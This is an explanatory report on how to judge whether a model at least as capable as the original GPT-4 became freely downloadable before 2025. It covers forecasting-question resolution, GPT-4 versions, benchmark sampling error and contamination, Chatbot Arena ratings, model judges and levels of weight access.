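# Whether a GPT-4-level model would be free to download and run locally by the end of 2024, and how to judge it

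## The question and the background needed to judge it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. OpenAI released GPT-4, one such model, in March 2023, and for about a year no other company clearly matched it. People could use GPT-4 only through servers that OpenAI or a partner controlled. Forecasters began to ask when anyone would be able to download a model of that quality. On 28 September 2023, Metaculus, a website that collects probabilities for future events, asked its users whether a model "at least as capable as original GPT-4" would be "widely available for download" before 1 January 2025.

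Metaculus' *Will a large language model (LLM) that is at least as capable* (2023) drew 108 forecasters (107 on one copy of its page) and resolved Yes on 23 July 2024, more than five months before the deadline. On the same day Meta, the owner of Facebook, released Llama 3.1 405B, a downloadable model whose published scores on several common tests were higher than the original GPT-4's. That release was probably the reason for the Yes, since the dates match. Copies of the question page do not confirm this, because they give the wording, dates and result but not the detailed rules for settling the question or the administrators' reasoning.

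Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher known for his forecasts of AI progress, opened a similar market on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. It was titled "GPT4 or better model available for download by EOY 2024?" (EOY means end of year). Its exact rules and final result are unconfirmed, so it cannot serve as a second verdict. However, Kokotajlo showed how he read his own question in a comment on another Manifold market, *Will any open-source model achieve GPT-4 level performance on MMLU through 2024*, which was about scores on a single exam-style test. That market's creator had just explained that he would count any model whose weights people outside the organisation could get, even if hackers had stolen it and shared it by torrent. Kokotajlo replied that in that case the question was "pretty much equivalent" to his, so a stolen model would probably have counted in his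 market too. Nobody can assume the same of the Metaculus question, whose title does not mention theft.

### Weights, downloads and the words for openness

A language model consists of a fairly short piece of code that sets out a sequence of calculations and a very long list of numbers, called weights, that the calculations use. To train a model, a developer feeds it text, measures how badly it predicts each next fragment, and adjusts all the weights slightly to improve the prediction. After trillions of fragments, the weights hold nearly everything the model has learned.

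Most of the expense of making a model goes into producing its weights, and someone who copies the finished file doesn't have to repeat that work. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that training the largest version of Meta's first LLaMA model, from February 2023, took 21 days on 2,048 high-end graphics processors. That version has 65 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one).

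Most people never handle a model's weights. When someone types a request into ChatGPT, OpenAI's computers run the model and send back only the answer. The developer therefore controls every use and can charge, keep records, refuse requests, close accounts and swap one model for another. In July 2024, for example, OpenAI replaced GPT-3.5 with the newer GPT-4o mini as the model ChatGPT users fall back on after reaching their three-hour limit, according to the technology site Digital Trends.

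A downloaded model runs on hardware that the user owns or rents, so the developer need not see the requests or the answers. The user can also train the model further on new data, which may remove safeguards the developer trained into it.

The developer also cannot take the model back. It can delete its own download page or attach stricter terms to the next release, but the weights are an ordinary computer file that anyone with a copy can duplicate exactly and run without contacting the developer. A court order might reach a company that hosts a copy, but not a hard disk that nobody knows about. This matters for forecasting as well as for safety, because a question about whether a model becomes available before a deadline needs only one release, and the developer could hardly undo that release later.

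Three terms describe these arrangements:

- An **open-weight model** is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever the licence says. State of AI, which publishes analysis of the field, adds that the term still applies when the training data and code stay private.
- An **open-source model** meets a stated standard of freedom to use, study, modify and share it, such as the standard of the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit organisation that maintains the accepted definition for software.
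- A **closed model** is one that outsiders can use only through its developer's or a partner's servers.

Epoch AI, a research group that keeps records on AI systems, compares models from several companies on its page *GPT-4o (Aug 2024)*. It lists the OpenAI and Anthropic models there as having closed weights and Meta's model, released on 23 July 2024, as having open weights.

Writers of forecasting questions were much less careful, and many wrote "open source" when they meant open-weight, as some admitted. The criteria of Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Delay from the best "closed-source" model release* define an open-source model as one available for download, and add that "open weight" would be the accurate term but fewer people understand it. In Manifold's *When will an open-source LLM be released with a better performance*, the term covers any model whose code and weights are both openly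 available, regardless of licence. The Metaculus title avoids the ambiguity by referring only to downloads. Anyone comparing results across these questions has to check which meaning each one uses.

### GPT-4 in March 2023

According to Digital Trends, GPT-4 was released on 14 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT. Individuals could use it through a paid ChatGPT subscription or Microsoft's Copilot. Companies could connect their own software to it through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. Duolingo, Stripe and Khan Academy were among the early adopters. Neither the individuals nor the companies received the model's weights.

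OpenAI also withheld details of how it built GPT-4. The technical report it published with the model omitted the number of weights, the network's design, the hardware, the amount of computation, the training data and the training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons.

Because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size or training compute, outsiders cannot establish that a new model equals GPT-4 by comparing those figures. (Metaculus users have also forecast when the public will be able to download a model trained with some multiple of GPT-4's compute, but those forecasts depend on outside estimates.) Outsiders have to compare performance instead. OpenAI did publish test scores, and question writers used them, especially the 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects from law to physics.

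When the Metaculus question covered in this report opened, six months after GPT-4's release, even well-funded companies with closed models had not clearly matched GPT-4. One measure of model quality is the leaderboard at chat.lmsys.org, where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *When will an LLM replace GPT-4 at the top* (NMorrison, 2023) asked Metaculus users when GPT-4 would lose first place there, which happened on 26 March 2024. That same month, the programmer Simon Willison listed several new competitors to GPT-4, including Inflection-2.5 from the start-up Inflection, and remarked that there had been none a month earlier. He also regretted that nobody could download the weights of any of them. The question covered in this report resolved Yes four months later. A forecaster in the spring of 2024 could have taken the news as evidence for either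 answer, because more companies were clearly learning to match GPT-4's quality, but all of those that had done so were keeping their weights private.

### How a forecasting question gets its answer

People can disagree about whether a model is "as good as GPT-4", so a forecasting question needs resolution criteria, the written rules for settling the question Yes or No. Metaculus compares them to a legal contract. If two careful readers reach different but reasonable interpretations, one of them will score badly through no fault of their own, and the combined forecast will mix answers to two different questions.

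Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* accordingly tell authors to define their terms, anticipate borderline cases and name a fallback in case a data source disappears. They also include the political scientist Philip Tetlock's clairvoyance test, under which someone who could see the future should be able to say definitively whether the criteria had been met. The GPT-4 question's title alone would be unlikely to pass, because a clairvoyant who had watched Meta's release in July 2024 would still need to know what "at least as capable" and "widely" meant.

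Some questions end without a Yes or a No. Metaculus has separated two such outcomes since April 2023. Administrators resolve a question as Ambiguous when the facts remain too uncertain, and they annul it when the facts are clear but an assumption behind the question has failed. Nobody receives a score in either case. Manifold uses the label N/A for a market that closes without an answer. This is a risk for questions about open models. *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023) asked about several years. The result was No for 2024 and Yes for 2025, and Metaculus annulled the part for 2026. "Frontier" refers to the best models at the time, which is harder to define than a single model from March 2023, such as GPT-4.

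Metaculus and Manifold differ mainly in who decides how a question resolves. On Metaculus, moderators review a question before it opens, users enter probabilities, and the site combines them into a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. Only administrators can resolve the question. On Manifold, users buy and sell shares in an outcome, the price serves as the probability, and the person who created the market normally resolves it. Under their guidance, Manifold moderators can correct a resolution that everyone agrees is wrong under the criteria, but they leave the creator's choice alone if it is defensible, "even if poorly".

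Manifold's *Will Meta release an open source language model that outperforms GPT-4* shows how much room that leaves. Its criteria required a higher average than GPT-4's on three named tests. Meta had not reported a score on one of them, HellaSwag, because of possible contamination, meaning test questions may have been in the training data. The creator dropped that test, looked at the other two and at the model's rating on the chat.lmsys.org leaderboard, judged the model to be open source, and resolved the market Yes. Most people would call that sensible, but early traders had bet under a different rule.

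Strict resolution criteria also have drawbacks. A commenter on *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, wrote that Metaculus questions quite often resolve against the common-sense answer because of a technicality, and that many people would not write questions at all if every one had to meet Metaculus's standard. The commenter also thought the average Manifold market was far too vague.

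Some evidence suggests that Metaculus is more accurate than Manifold. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/24/23* (2023) reports a comparison by Nikos Bosse of 64 questions that ran on both sites. The mean Brier score (the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where lower is better) was 0.084 for Metaculus and 0.107 for Manifold. These scores measure forecasting accuracy, so they are little help in judging whether a given market was resolved fairly.

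### Why people asked

Some saw a downloadable model of GPT-4's quality as a way to become independent of suppliers. A business that builds on a closed model depends on its supplier's prices, rules and survival. For example, Willison noted that Microsoft had more or less acquired Inflection two weeks after Inflection-2.5 came out, and that further development of Inflection's models was unlikely. Owners of a downloaded model can keep running it after its maker stops developing it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, declared in October 2023 that open-source models would soon be "unbeatable". Traders in Manifold's market *Is LeCun right that open-source AI will soon become 'unbeatable'* later put the chance of his claim being decisively true by the end of 2025 at 12% at one point.

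Others asked because they were worried. The creator of the MMLU market said the spirit of his question was "malicious use and proliferation potential", which is why he counted stolen models and ignored licences. If a closed model turns out to help with fraud or hacking, its developer can add a filter or shut off the user. The developer can't do either once someone has downloaded the model, so any other defence against models of a given level has to be ready by the time open models reach it.

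The date also indicates how fast AI capabilities spread in general. *Long list of AI questions* includes one on how long an open model would take to match GPT-4 on MMLU, near another about the gap between the first AI able to automate 65% of current labour and a free program of equal ability. The same list appeared in December 2023 as *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023), with a recommendation that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, use its questions in forecasting and research projects. People could use GPT-4 as an early test of how long such gaps last, because it was a well-known closed model with a known release date.

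These motives lead to different definitions. Someone who fears misuse will count a stolen file whatever its licence, while a company that wants to build a product on the model has to care whether the file was stolen and what the licence allows.

### Four decisions for the resolver

OpenAI kept improving GPT-4 under the same name, so judging whether another model matches it requires choosing a version. Metaculus specified the original. In Manifold's *Will an open source model beat GPT-4 in 2024*, the creator named GPT-4-1106, a version from November 2023. Manifold's *Will an open-source LLM beat or match GPT-4* specified no version, and traders asked "Which GPT-4?" and whether GPT-4o, from May 2024, was included. Whoever resolves the question must also choose the tests on which a rival has to match GPT-4.

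**What counts as available.** Some developers have released weights only to approved researchers, some under licences that restrict business use, and some without the code to run them. Traders in Manifold's *Will an open source model beat GPT4* disagreed about whether weights without code should count. One asked whether a torrent of just the weights would qualify, since the French company Mistral had released a model that way. Another recommended against counting it, arguing that nobody can run a model from the weights alone.

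**Whether leaks count.** A leak makes weights public without the developer's permission. When Metaculus wanted a forecast specifically about leaks, it named them in the question's title. *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available* (2022) covered release of Meta's OPT-175B model "via a leak or hack", and resolved No. The title of the GPT-4 question neither includes leaks nor rules them out.

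**What local use requires.** A computer can have enough disk space to download a model but too little memory to run it. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up about 810 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each, far more than the memory of an ordinary home computer. The title of the Metaculus question requires only that the model can be downloaded. Anyone asking whether it can be run locally also needs to specify the machine and the speed.

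## Choosing which GPT-4 to match and how to test for a match

Between March 2023 and November 2024, OpenAI released at least eight models under the name GPT-4 or a variation on it, such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. Each version has a dated label and stays frozen, because the versions differ in style and, as the newsletter Ben's Bites explains, some developers need consistent output so that their apps don't break. Their ratings and test scores varied considerably:

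| Version | Released | Arena rating, March 2024 | MMLU | GPQA | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0314 (the original) | 14 March 2023 | 1185 | – | – | – |
| gpt-4-0613 | 13 June 2023 | 1158 | – | – | – |
| gpt-4-1106-preview (GPT-4 Turbo) | 6 November 2023 | 1251 | 84.7% | 42.5% | 83.7% |
| gpt-4-0125-preview (GPT-4 Turbo) | January 2024 | 1248 | 85.4% | 41.4% | 86.6% |
| gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09 | April 2024 | – | 86.7% | 49.3% | 88.2% |
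| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | May 2024 | – | 87.2% | 49.9% | 91.0% |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | August 2024 | – | 88.7% | 53.1% | 90.2% |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | November 2024 | – | 85.7% | 46.0% | 90.2% |

The ratings come from Chatbot Arena, the voting site at chat.lmsys.org, as reported in Tom's Guide's *Claude takes the top spot in AI chatbot ranking*. The percentages come from *simple-evals*, a collection of testing programs that OpenAI published with its results. MMLU is an exam covering 57 subjects, GPQA consists of graduate-level questions that a simple web search won't answer, and HumanEval tests programming. A dash means the source has no score for that version.

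Newer versions were not always better. The original rated 27 points above its June 2023 successor. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post by the research organisation that ran the site, reports a larger gap the previous December, 1201 to 1152, when LMSYS first counted the two versions' votes separately. LMSYS suspected the comparison might be unfair, because the original had left the site in the summer and had never faced the models added later. LMSYS put the original back online, and its results held up over about 1,000 new votes.

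GPT-4 Turbo rated well above both, but it was not clearly better at everything. The developers of Mentat AI, a coding assistant, tested it against the original GPT-4 on 122 programming tasks. The original solved 86 and Turbo solved 84, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI GPT-4 Turbo*, a difference small enough to be chance. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), a study of machine-written text, describes Turbo as a smaller variant that gave something up for speed, although OpenAI has not published either model's size. The gap between two versions also depends on the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4 model for ChatGPT and via API* (2024) reports that OpenAI's April 2024 update raised Turbo's GPQA score by 7.9 points but its MMLU score by only 1.3. The last GPT-4o of 2024 scored lower on MMLU and GPQA than the one before it.

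This is why people asked "Which GPT-4?" under several markets. In the March 2024 ratings, the open-weight model Qwen1.5-72B-Chat stood at 1148, 10 points below the June 2023 version of GPT-4, 37 below the original and 103 below the first GPT-4 Turbo. Manifold's *Will an Open Source Large Language Model Surpass GPT-4 in Elo Rating* didn't specify a version of GPT-4. When a trader asked which one it meant, the creator answered "Any of them." That could mean that a model had to beat only the weakest version, then rated 1158, or every version, the strongest of which was rated 1251.

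Metaculus named the original GPT-4 as the model to match, and other question writers should do the same. That version was frozen in March 2023 and cannot improve before the deadline, so forecasters only have to predict the progress of open models.

### What the original scored

Three tests from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) come up repeatedly:

- MMLU, on which GPT-4 scored 86.4%, has four options per question, so guessing earns about 25%.
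- HumanEval, on which it scored 67.0%, gives the model the beginning of a short Python program and asks it to write the rest. The evaluator then runs the code to see whether it works.
- GSM8K, on which it scored 92.0%, consists of grade-school arithmetic problems that take several steps. In one of them, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, she eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The model has to work out that she earns $18.

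OpenAI got these scores from the base model, which was trained only to predict text. The public used a version with further training on human feedback. OpenAI found that the two did equally well, on average, on multiple-choice exam questions, so the difference may not matter much for MMLU, though it could matter more for programming. Developers of open-weight models often release both kinds, and a resolver should avoid comparing one company's base model with another's finished chatbot.

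OpenAI included some of GSM8K's practice questions, which are separate from its test questions, in GPT-4's training data. This is legitimate and OpenAI disclosed it, but it puts a rival that wasn't trained on the practice questions at a disadvantage when GSM8K scores are compared.

GPT-4 also accepts images, so someone could argue that a text-only model is not "at least as capable". For its technical report, OpenAI ran each exam with and without images, which gives some idea of how much they contributed to the results. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the bar exam both ways. On the mathematical part of the Graduate Record Examination, an entrance test for postgraduate study, images raised it from about the 62nd percentile to the 80th. With images, it scored higher on one American mathematics competition and lower on another.

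Image input should count only if the question mentions it. The Metaculus title refers to a "large language model", and the three tests above contain only text. Requiring image input could have changed the result, since Llama 3.1 405B, which is probably why the question resolved Yes, does not accept images. A company that wants to replace GPT-4 for reading scanned forms needs a different question whose rules include a test of image understanding.

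### Fixed benchmarks

A fixed benchmark is a list of questions with known answers. It takes few resources to run, and two people who run it the same way should get almost the same result. MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K are examples.

Even a perfectly fair benchmark has sampling error, because its questions are only a sample of the questions someone might have asked. If a model would answer a share p of all such questions correctly, its score on n of them will typically miss p by about

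√(p × (1 − p) / n)

which is the standard error. MMLU has about 14,000 questions. At GPT-4's score, the standard error is √(0.864 × 0.136 / 14,000), or about 0.3 percentage points. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the standard error there is √(0.67 × 0.33 / 164), about 3.7 points. A range of two standard errors either way covers the true value about 95% of the time. GPT-4's 67.0% on HumanEval is therefore compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 60% and 74%.

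The gap between two models is less certain still, because both scores have errors. Its standard error is about 1.4 times that of a single score, so roughly 0.4 points for MMLU and 5.2 for HumanEval. A rival that scores 70% on HumanEval has solved five more problems than GPT-4, and nobody should conclude from this that it is the better programmer. (An evaluator who has both models' answers to every problem can be somewhat more precise, by looking only at the problems where one succeeded and the other failed.)

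Prompt settings can change a score more than sampling error does. OpenAI gave GPT-4 five solved examples before each MMLU question (5-shot) and none for HumanEval. In *simple-evals*, its engineers later used no examples for most tests and told the model to reason step by step before answering. They warned that results depend heavily on such choices.

Ignoring the warning leads to strange conclusions. The first GPT-4 Turbo scored 84.7% on MMLU under the later settings, against the original GPT-4's published 86.4%. On HumanEval it scored 83.7%, against 67.0%. Taken literally, these figures mean Turbo was worse than GPT-4 at exams and far better at programming, but Mentat's direct comparison found the two about equal at programming. OpenAI did not list the original under the new settings, so the table doesn't show how much of either difference comes from the model. The table also includes competitors'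 models, such as Llama 3.1 405B, with scores that OpenAI took from other reports and with the prompt marked "unknown", so even scores in the same table may come from tests run by different people in different ways.

Benchmarks also change when their makers correct mistakes. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) describes corrections to a test of office tasks. The same GPT-4 model scored 49% on the original version and 57% on the corrected one. The corrections changed the wording or official answer of only 56 tasks, about 8% of the total, and made the marking of some others fairer. A rival that scored 55% on the corrected version would beat GPT-4's old score but not its new one.

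### The 13B model that scored like GPT-4

Contamination is the most serious weakness of fixed benchmarks. The questions are public and models are trained on huge amounts of public text, so a high score may show only that the model was trained on the answers.

Developers usually look for contamination by searching the training data for long strings of characters that also occur in the test. OpenAI searched for matches of 50 characters when it checked GPT-4. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, tested whether this kind of search is enough. They had a language model reword each test question without changing its meaning. If the search still matched the new version, the model reworded it again. They then trained small models from Meta on the reworded questions and tested them on the originals.

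The models had 13 billion weights, far fewer than the largest open models of the time. Their scores before and after the extra training were as follows:

| Test | 13B model before | 13B model after | Original GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 54.8% | 85.9% | 86.4% |
| HumanEval | 36.0% | 81.1% | 67.0% |
| GSM8K | 28.7% | 95.3% | 92.0% |

A resolver who looked only at these benchmarks would have declared a GPT-4-level model available in November 2023, eight months before Llama 3.1 405B was released. But that model was small and had memorised the three tests, so nobody would have regarded it as GPT-4's equal.

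Yang and colleagues cheated on purpose to see what was possible, but the same thing can happen by accident, especially when developers train on text that another model wrote. The researchers found reworded versions of 12.8% of HumanEval's problems in CodeAlpaca, a set of programming exercises that an OpenAI model had generated. In two popular collections of training data, the overlap with HumanEval was between 8% and 18%.

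Open weights are only of limited help in finding out whether a model was trained on the test questions, because the more reliable checks require the training data, which many developers of open-weight models keep private. With only the model, an outsider can give it the first half of a test question and see whether it completes the rest from memory. This check usually misses models that have learned reworded versions of the questions.

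GPT-4's own scores are also contaminated. OpenAI found 25% of HumanEval in its training data, as Yang and colleagues point out. *Competition-Level Problems are Effective LLM Evaluators* (2023) compares GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo on programming-contest problems from different dates. GPT-4, whose training data mostly ends in September 2021, did worse on problems published after that. Turbo, whose data runs to April 2023, did better than GPT-4 on problems published between those dates, but its performance also dropped on newer ones. Later contests might have been harder, but that alone probably wouldn't make each model's performance drop near the end of its own training data.

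A model as capable as GPT-4 may therefore fall short of GPT-4's published scores if it wasn't trained on the test questions, and a weaker model may reach them if it was. The best remedy is a test written after both models finished training, such as a recent contest or exam.

### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena avoids the problem of public questions by letting visitors write their own. Visitors see answers from two models and can vote for one of them, "tie" or "both are bad", and they learn which models wrote the answers only after voting (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024). By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people.

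The site turned these votes into Elo ratings, which chess players have long used. If model A has rating R_A and model B has rating R_B, the expected chance that A wins is

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Only the difference between the ratings matters. If A leads by 30 points, the exponent is −30/400, or −0.075. Ten to that power is about 0.84, and 1/1.84 is about 0.54, so A should win about 54% of votes. Someone who compared a handful of answers would hardly notice that lead. With a 100-point lead, the expected share is 64%. The first GPT-4 Turbo led the original GPT-4 by 66 points in March 2024, which gives an expected share of about 59%.

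It takes around 500 direct votes to distinguish a true win rate of 54% from an even split with 95% confidence. Arena had far more than that for the main GPT-4 versions, but a newly released model may not reach that number before a deadline.

In December 2023 LMSYS replaced the traditional Elo system with the Bradley–Terry model because the language models it rates are frozen. Elo updates ratings after each game and gives recent games more weight, which makes sense for chess players, who improve and decline. Bradley–Terry uses all the votes at once and finds the ratings that make them most probable. A tie counts as half a win for each side. The formula has the same form as the one above, so a 30-point lead still means the same thing.

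To test how reliable the voters are, Chiang and colleagues had graduate students rejudge 160 battles between GPT-4 Turbo and two weaker models, using a search engine to check facts. The students agreed with the original voters in 73% to 83% of cases and with each other in 79% to 90%, so some of the disagreement is a matter of taste. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the remaining difference to voters who made mistakes or missed factual errors.

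The result also depends on what people ask about. When GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 beat Llama-2-70b-chat, an open-weight model from Meta, on 97% of requests to program a game in Python but only 53% of requests for film recommendations. If Arena's visitors had asked mainly about films, an open-weight model might have seemed to match GPT-4 in 2023. Chiang and colleagues expect most visitors to be hobbyists and researchers, whose questions may not resemble those of a hospital or a law firm.

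Visitors also reward presentation. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) tries to separate style from content by adjusting for the length of answers and for formatting such as headings and lists, which changed the ranking. The organisers had wanted to know why the small GPT-4o mini did so well and Anthropic's Claude models did worse than their reputation. LMArena's later *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extends the method to emoji and emotional tone. A developer can therefore raise a model's rating by training it to write longer, neater and more cheerful answers, so anyone using the rating to measure capability should use the adjusted version.

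People's standards rise too. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes on models that had not changed, including the original GPT-4. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes grew by 1.7 percentage points a month. The same voters became harsher over time, and changes in the kinds of request did not explain this. However, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner was flat in 2024, so the higher standards did not change which model people preferred.

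So a resolver can rely on direct comparisons between a new model and gpt-4-0314 from the same period. It would be a mistake to compare how satisfied people are with the new model now to how satisfied they were with GPT-4 in 2023. Comparing ratings from different dates is also risky because the set of rivals changes. The original GPT-4's rating fell from 1201 to 1185 between December 2023 and March 2024, though the model itself did not change. The Arena market's rules compare the highest rating recorded for an open-source model with GPT-4's rating at the end of December 2024, so they seem to allow comparing ratings from different dates.

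### A language model as the judge

Collecting human votes is slow, so researchers often ask a language model to vote instead. AlpacaEval gives a set of requests to the candidate and to a reference model, then asks a third model, often a version of GPT-4, which answer is better. The candidate's score is its win rate against the reference.

Manifold's *Will an open-source LLM beat or match GPT-4* required an open-source model to come within a 1% win rate of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, with any evaluator. A trader could therefore try several evaluators and present the most favourable result. The margin is also smaller than the test can reliably measure. On a set of 500 requests, one percentage point is five answers, and the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 2.2 points.

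Model judges share some of the voters' weaknesses, notably a preference for long answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) corrects for length by fitting a statistical model that predicts the judge's preference from the difference in length and other features, then calculating what the judge would have preferred had both answers been equally long. This raised the correlation with Arena's ranking from 0.94 to 0.98.

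That agreement with Arena is impressive, but Arena's visitors also like a certain style. Studies that compare judges' verdicts with facts are more worrying. Feuer et al. (2025), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, found that model judges' preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of knowledge, safety or the ability to follow instructions. *Style Over Substance* (2025), a separate study, reports that answers with factual errors got better marks than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. It proposed marking each quality, such as accuracy, separately. This improved model judges' verdicts but made no significant difference to those of crowds.

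If a resolver does want a model judge, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* reports results from a more suitable test than AlpacaEval. The test compares each candidate with gpt-4-0314 itself on 500 requests and scores it from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is a tie. GPT-4 Turbo's April 2024 version scored 0.685 and the first GPT-4o scored 0.668. With 500 requests, that difference is too small to rank the two, but the judge rated both clearly above the original. I would be reluctant to resolve anything on this test alone, given what Feuer et al. found.

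### A fixed standard and a moving one

All of these methods can compare a model with either the original GPT-4 or the best model of the day, but the two comparisons answer very different questions. Chen and colleagues estimate that a typical model on Arena in August 2024 would have scored about 78% against a typical one from May 2023. An open model could therefore improve a great deal over that period and still be behind the best model.

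RyanBeck and colleagues opened their Metaculus question about a "frontier" open-source model twelve days after the GPT-4 question opened. It resolved No for 2024 and Yes for 2025. Forecasters had not expected the Yes, giving it a 15% chance at one point, apparently late in 2024. The exact definition of "frontier" is unconfirmed, as is Metaculus's reason for annulling the 2026 part of the question. Metaculus had annulled that part by early November 2025, about two months before the date in question. Administrators could not yet have been arguing about which models existed on that date, so the problem was probably with the question's terms.

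Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about advanced AI, also used a moving standard in his Manifold market on LeCun's claim about "unbeatable" open-source models. It would resolve Yes if, at the end of 2025, open-source models were decisively more powerful or more cost-efficient than closed ones. Open models would meet this standard if they filled all the leaderboards, with the successors of GPT-4 and Claude far behind, or if most business spending on running models went to open ones. If it was hard to tell, the market would resolve No. Yudkowsky defined "open source" broadly enough to include Meta's licence.

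The market resolved No. In the comments, one trader had written that Llama 3.1 405B closed the gap a year and a half before the deadline, and another that it matched GPT-4o. Neither could settle the market, because closed models kept improving until the end of 2025. Other traders argued that open models already offered the best quality for the price. One complained that the rules would resolve the market No even if LeCun was right in spirit, and another pointed out that the figures on business spending are not public.

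I think the complaint is fair, but Yudkowsky said in advance what would happen in an unclear case, so traders could see that doubt favoured No. His rule also reflects how strong a claim "unbeatable" is. FutureSearch, a forecasting firm, reported in 2026 that no open-weight model had ever held first place alone on the broad indices of model quality. On Arena, the leading closed model was 36 points ahead of the best open-weight one, which by the Elo formula means winning about 55% of votes between the two. The question would still resolve No with that gap, even though it is small for most users.

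A moving standard suits someone who wants to know whether open developers can compete with closed ones. It is the wrong choice for someone worried about what people can do with a GPT-4-level model, because such a model does not become less dangerous when a better closed model appears.

### A test that someone could actually apply

For the question as Metaculus asked it, I would compare the candidate with gpt-4-0314, using text input only and at least three benchmarks. One should test knowledge, as MMLU does, and another should test programming. A third should consist of questions published after both models finished training, so that neither can have memorised them. A single evaluator who did not develop the candidate should run both models with the same version of each benchmark, the same prompts and the same marking.

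The rules also need a margin for sampling error. If "at least as capable" means scoring at least as high as GPT-4, an equally capable model will fail any one test about half the time. If the errors on the three tests are independent, it will pass all three only about one time in eight. Allowing a model to trail GPT-4 by up to two standard errors of the difference in scores raises that chance to about 93%.

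This margin would be under one point for MMLU and more than ten for HumanEval, and a ten-point margin is too generous to be useful. A larger set of programming problems would be better than HumanEval, and about 2,000 would bring the margin down to three points. Any margin can let slightly weaker models pass. A model truly three points worse than GPT-4 on each of three tests with a three-point margin would still pass them all about one time in eight. Someone worried about misuse can probably accept that, since a model three points below GPT-4 is nearly as useful to a criminal. A buyer looking for a replacement may want a narrower margin and more questions.

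Arena votes are a good additional check if both models are on the site at the same time and the organisers have adjusted for style. I would use them to catch a model that has learned the benchmarks and little else. The 13B models in Yang and colleagues' experiment would probably have lost badly to GPT-4 on questions written by visitors.

The rules must also state what happens if a score is missing, as one was in the market on whether Meta would outperform GPT-4. The reference model can also become unavailable. In June 2023 OpenAI's service automatically switched from gpt-4-0314 to the next version, and LMSYS later had to bring the original back to test whether it had been better. Whoever writes the question should run gpt-4-0314 through the tests on the day the question opens and publish its answers and the exact prompts.

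## Deciding what counts as an unrestricted public download

Once a model has matched the original GPT-4, the resolver has to decide whether the public can get it. The Metaculus title requires the model to be "widely available for download". That excludes a model available only as a chatbot on a company's website, but it doesn't settle whether a model counts if its developer approves only researchers, forbids business use or makes people accept a contract first.

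### Seven levels of access

*How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer, 2023) offers a scale for such cases. Brammer wrote it for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, with a working group of AI developers and researchers. The last column below applies her scale to the Metaculus title.

| Level | What outsiders get | Brammer's examples | Widely available for download? |
|---|---|---|---|
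| 0. Fully closed | Nothing | Gopher, Imagen | No |
| 1. Paper publication | A technical description | – | No |
| 2. Query API | Answers from the developer's servers | An OpenAI chatbot | No |
| 3. Modular API | Answers, plus some insight into the model's components | – | No |
| 4. Gated download | Files, after registering or applying | OPT-175B | Depends on the gate |
| 5. Non-gated download | Files, without tracking, payment or terms of use | – | Yes, if the weights are among them |
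| 6. Fully open | Every component | BLOOM, Mistral 7B | Yes |

Level 4 is the difficult one because it covers very different restrictions on access. When Meta announced its first LLaMA model in February 2023, it decided case by case which academics, officials and industry researchers could have the weights. For Llama 3.1, it asked people to accept a licence. A licence requirement is compatible with "widely available" if anyone who accepts the terms can download the model, but having the developer's staff choose among applicants is not.

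Metaculus seems to have taken the same view. If it resolved the question Yes because of Llama 3.1 405B, it accepted a Level 4 release, since people had to sign Meta's licence before they could inspect the weights, according to the European Open Source AI Index. Its 2022 question about a possible leak of OPT-175B would also have made no sense if access by application already counted as public.

Resolvers can test a gated download by asking a few people in different countries, none of them connected to the developer, to request the file, then checking whether most of them receive it within a few days.

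Level 5 is too strict if taken literally, because almost every developer attaches some terms of use. For example, DEV.co's *Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct* lists Alibaba's model of that name as available without a gate on Hugging Face, a website where developers share model files. But the model comes with a licence, so it falls somewhere between Levels 4 and 5. Brammer also notes that developers may hold back parts of a downloadable model, including the weights, so a forecasting question should specify that the weights must be downloadable.

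A gate on the developer's own page may not keep many people out, because others may be allowed to repost the model without one. Mistral AI's research licence for Mistral Large 2 lets people share copies non-commercially, with no gate, if they include the licence and a short notice. In *Legal issue(s)*, the user patrickvonplaten (2024) asked an unofficial community group that had reposted a Mistral model to add the licence and a gate or take the model down. A member replied that the group had added the licence. It is worth looking for lawful copies elsewhere before deciding that a gate made a model unavailable.

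### Three meanings of "unrestricted"

An "unrestricted" model may mean one that anyone can download, one whose licence permits any use, or one that answers any request. A model can meet one of these conditions and fail another. Anyone could download Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, but a company with a popular enough product needed Alibaba's permission to use it. A model whose licence permits any use could still be trained to refuse questions about explosives. A chatbot could answer nearly any request even though its users can't download the model.

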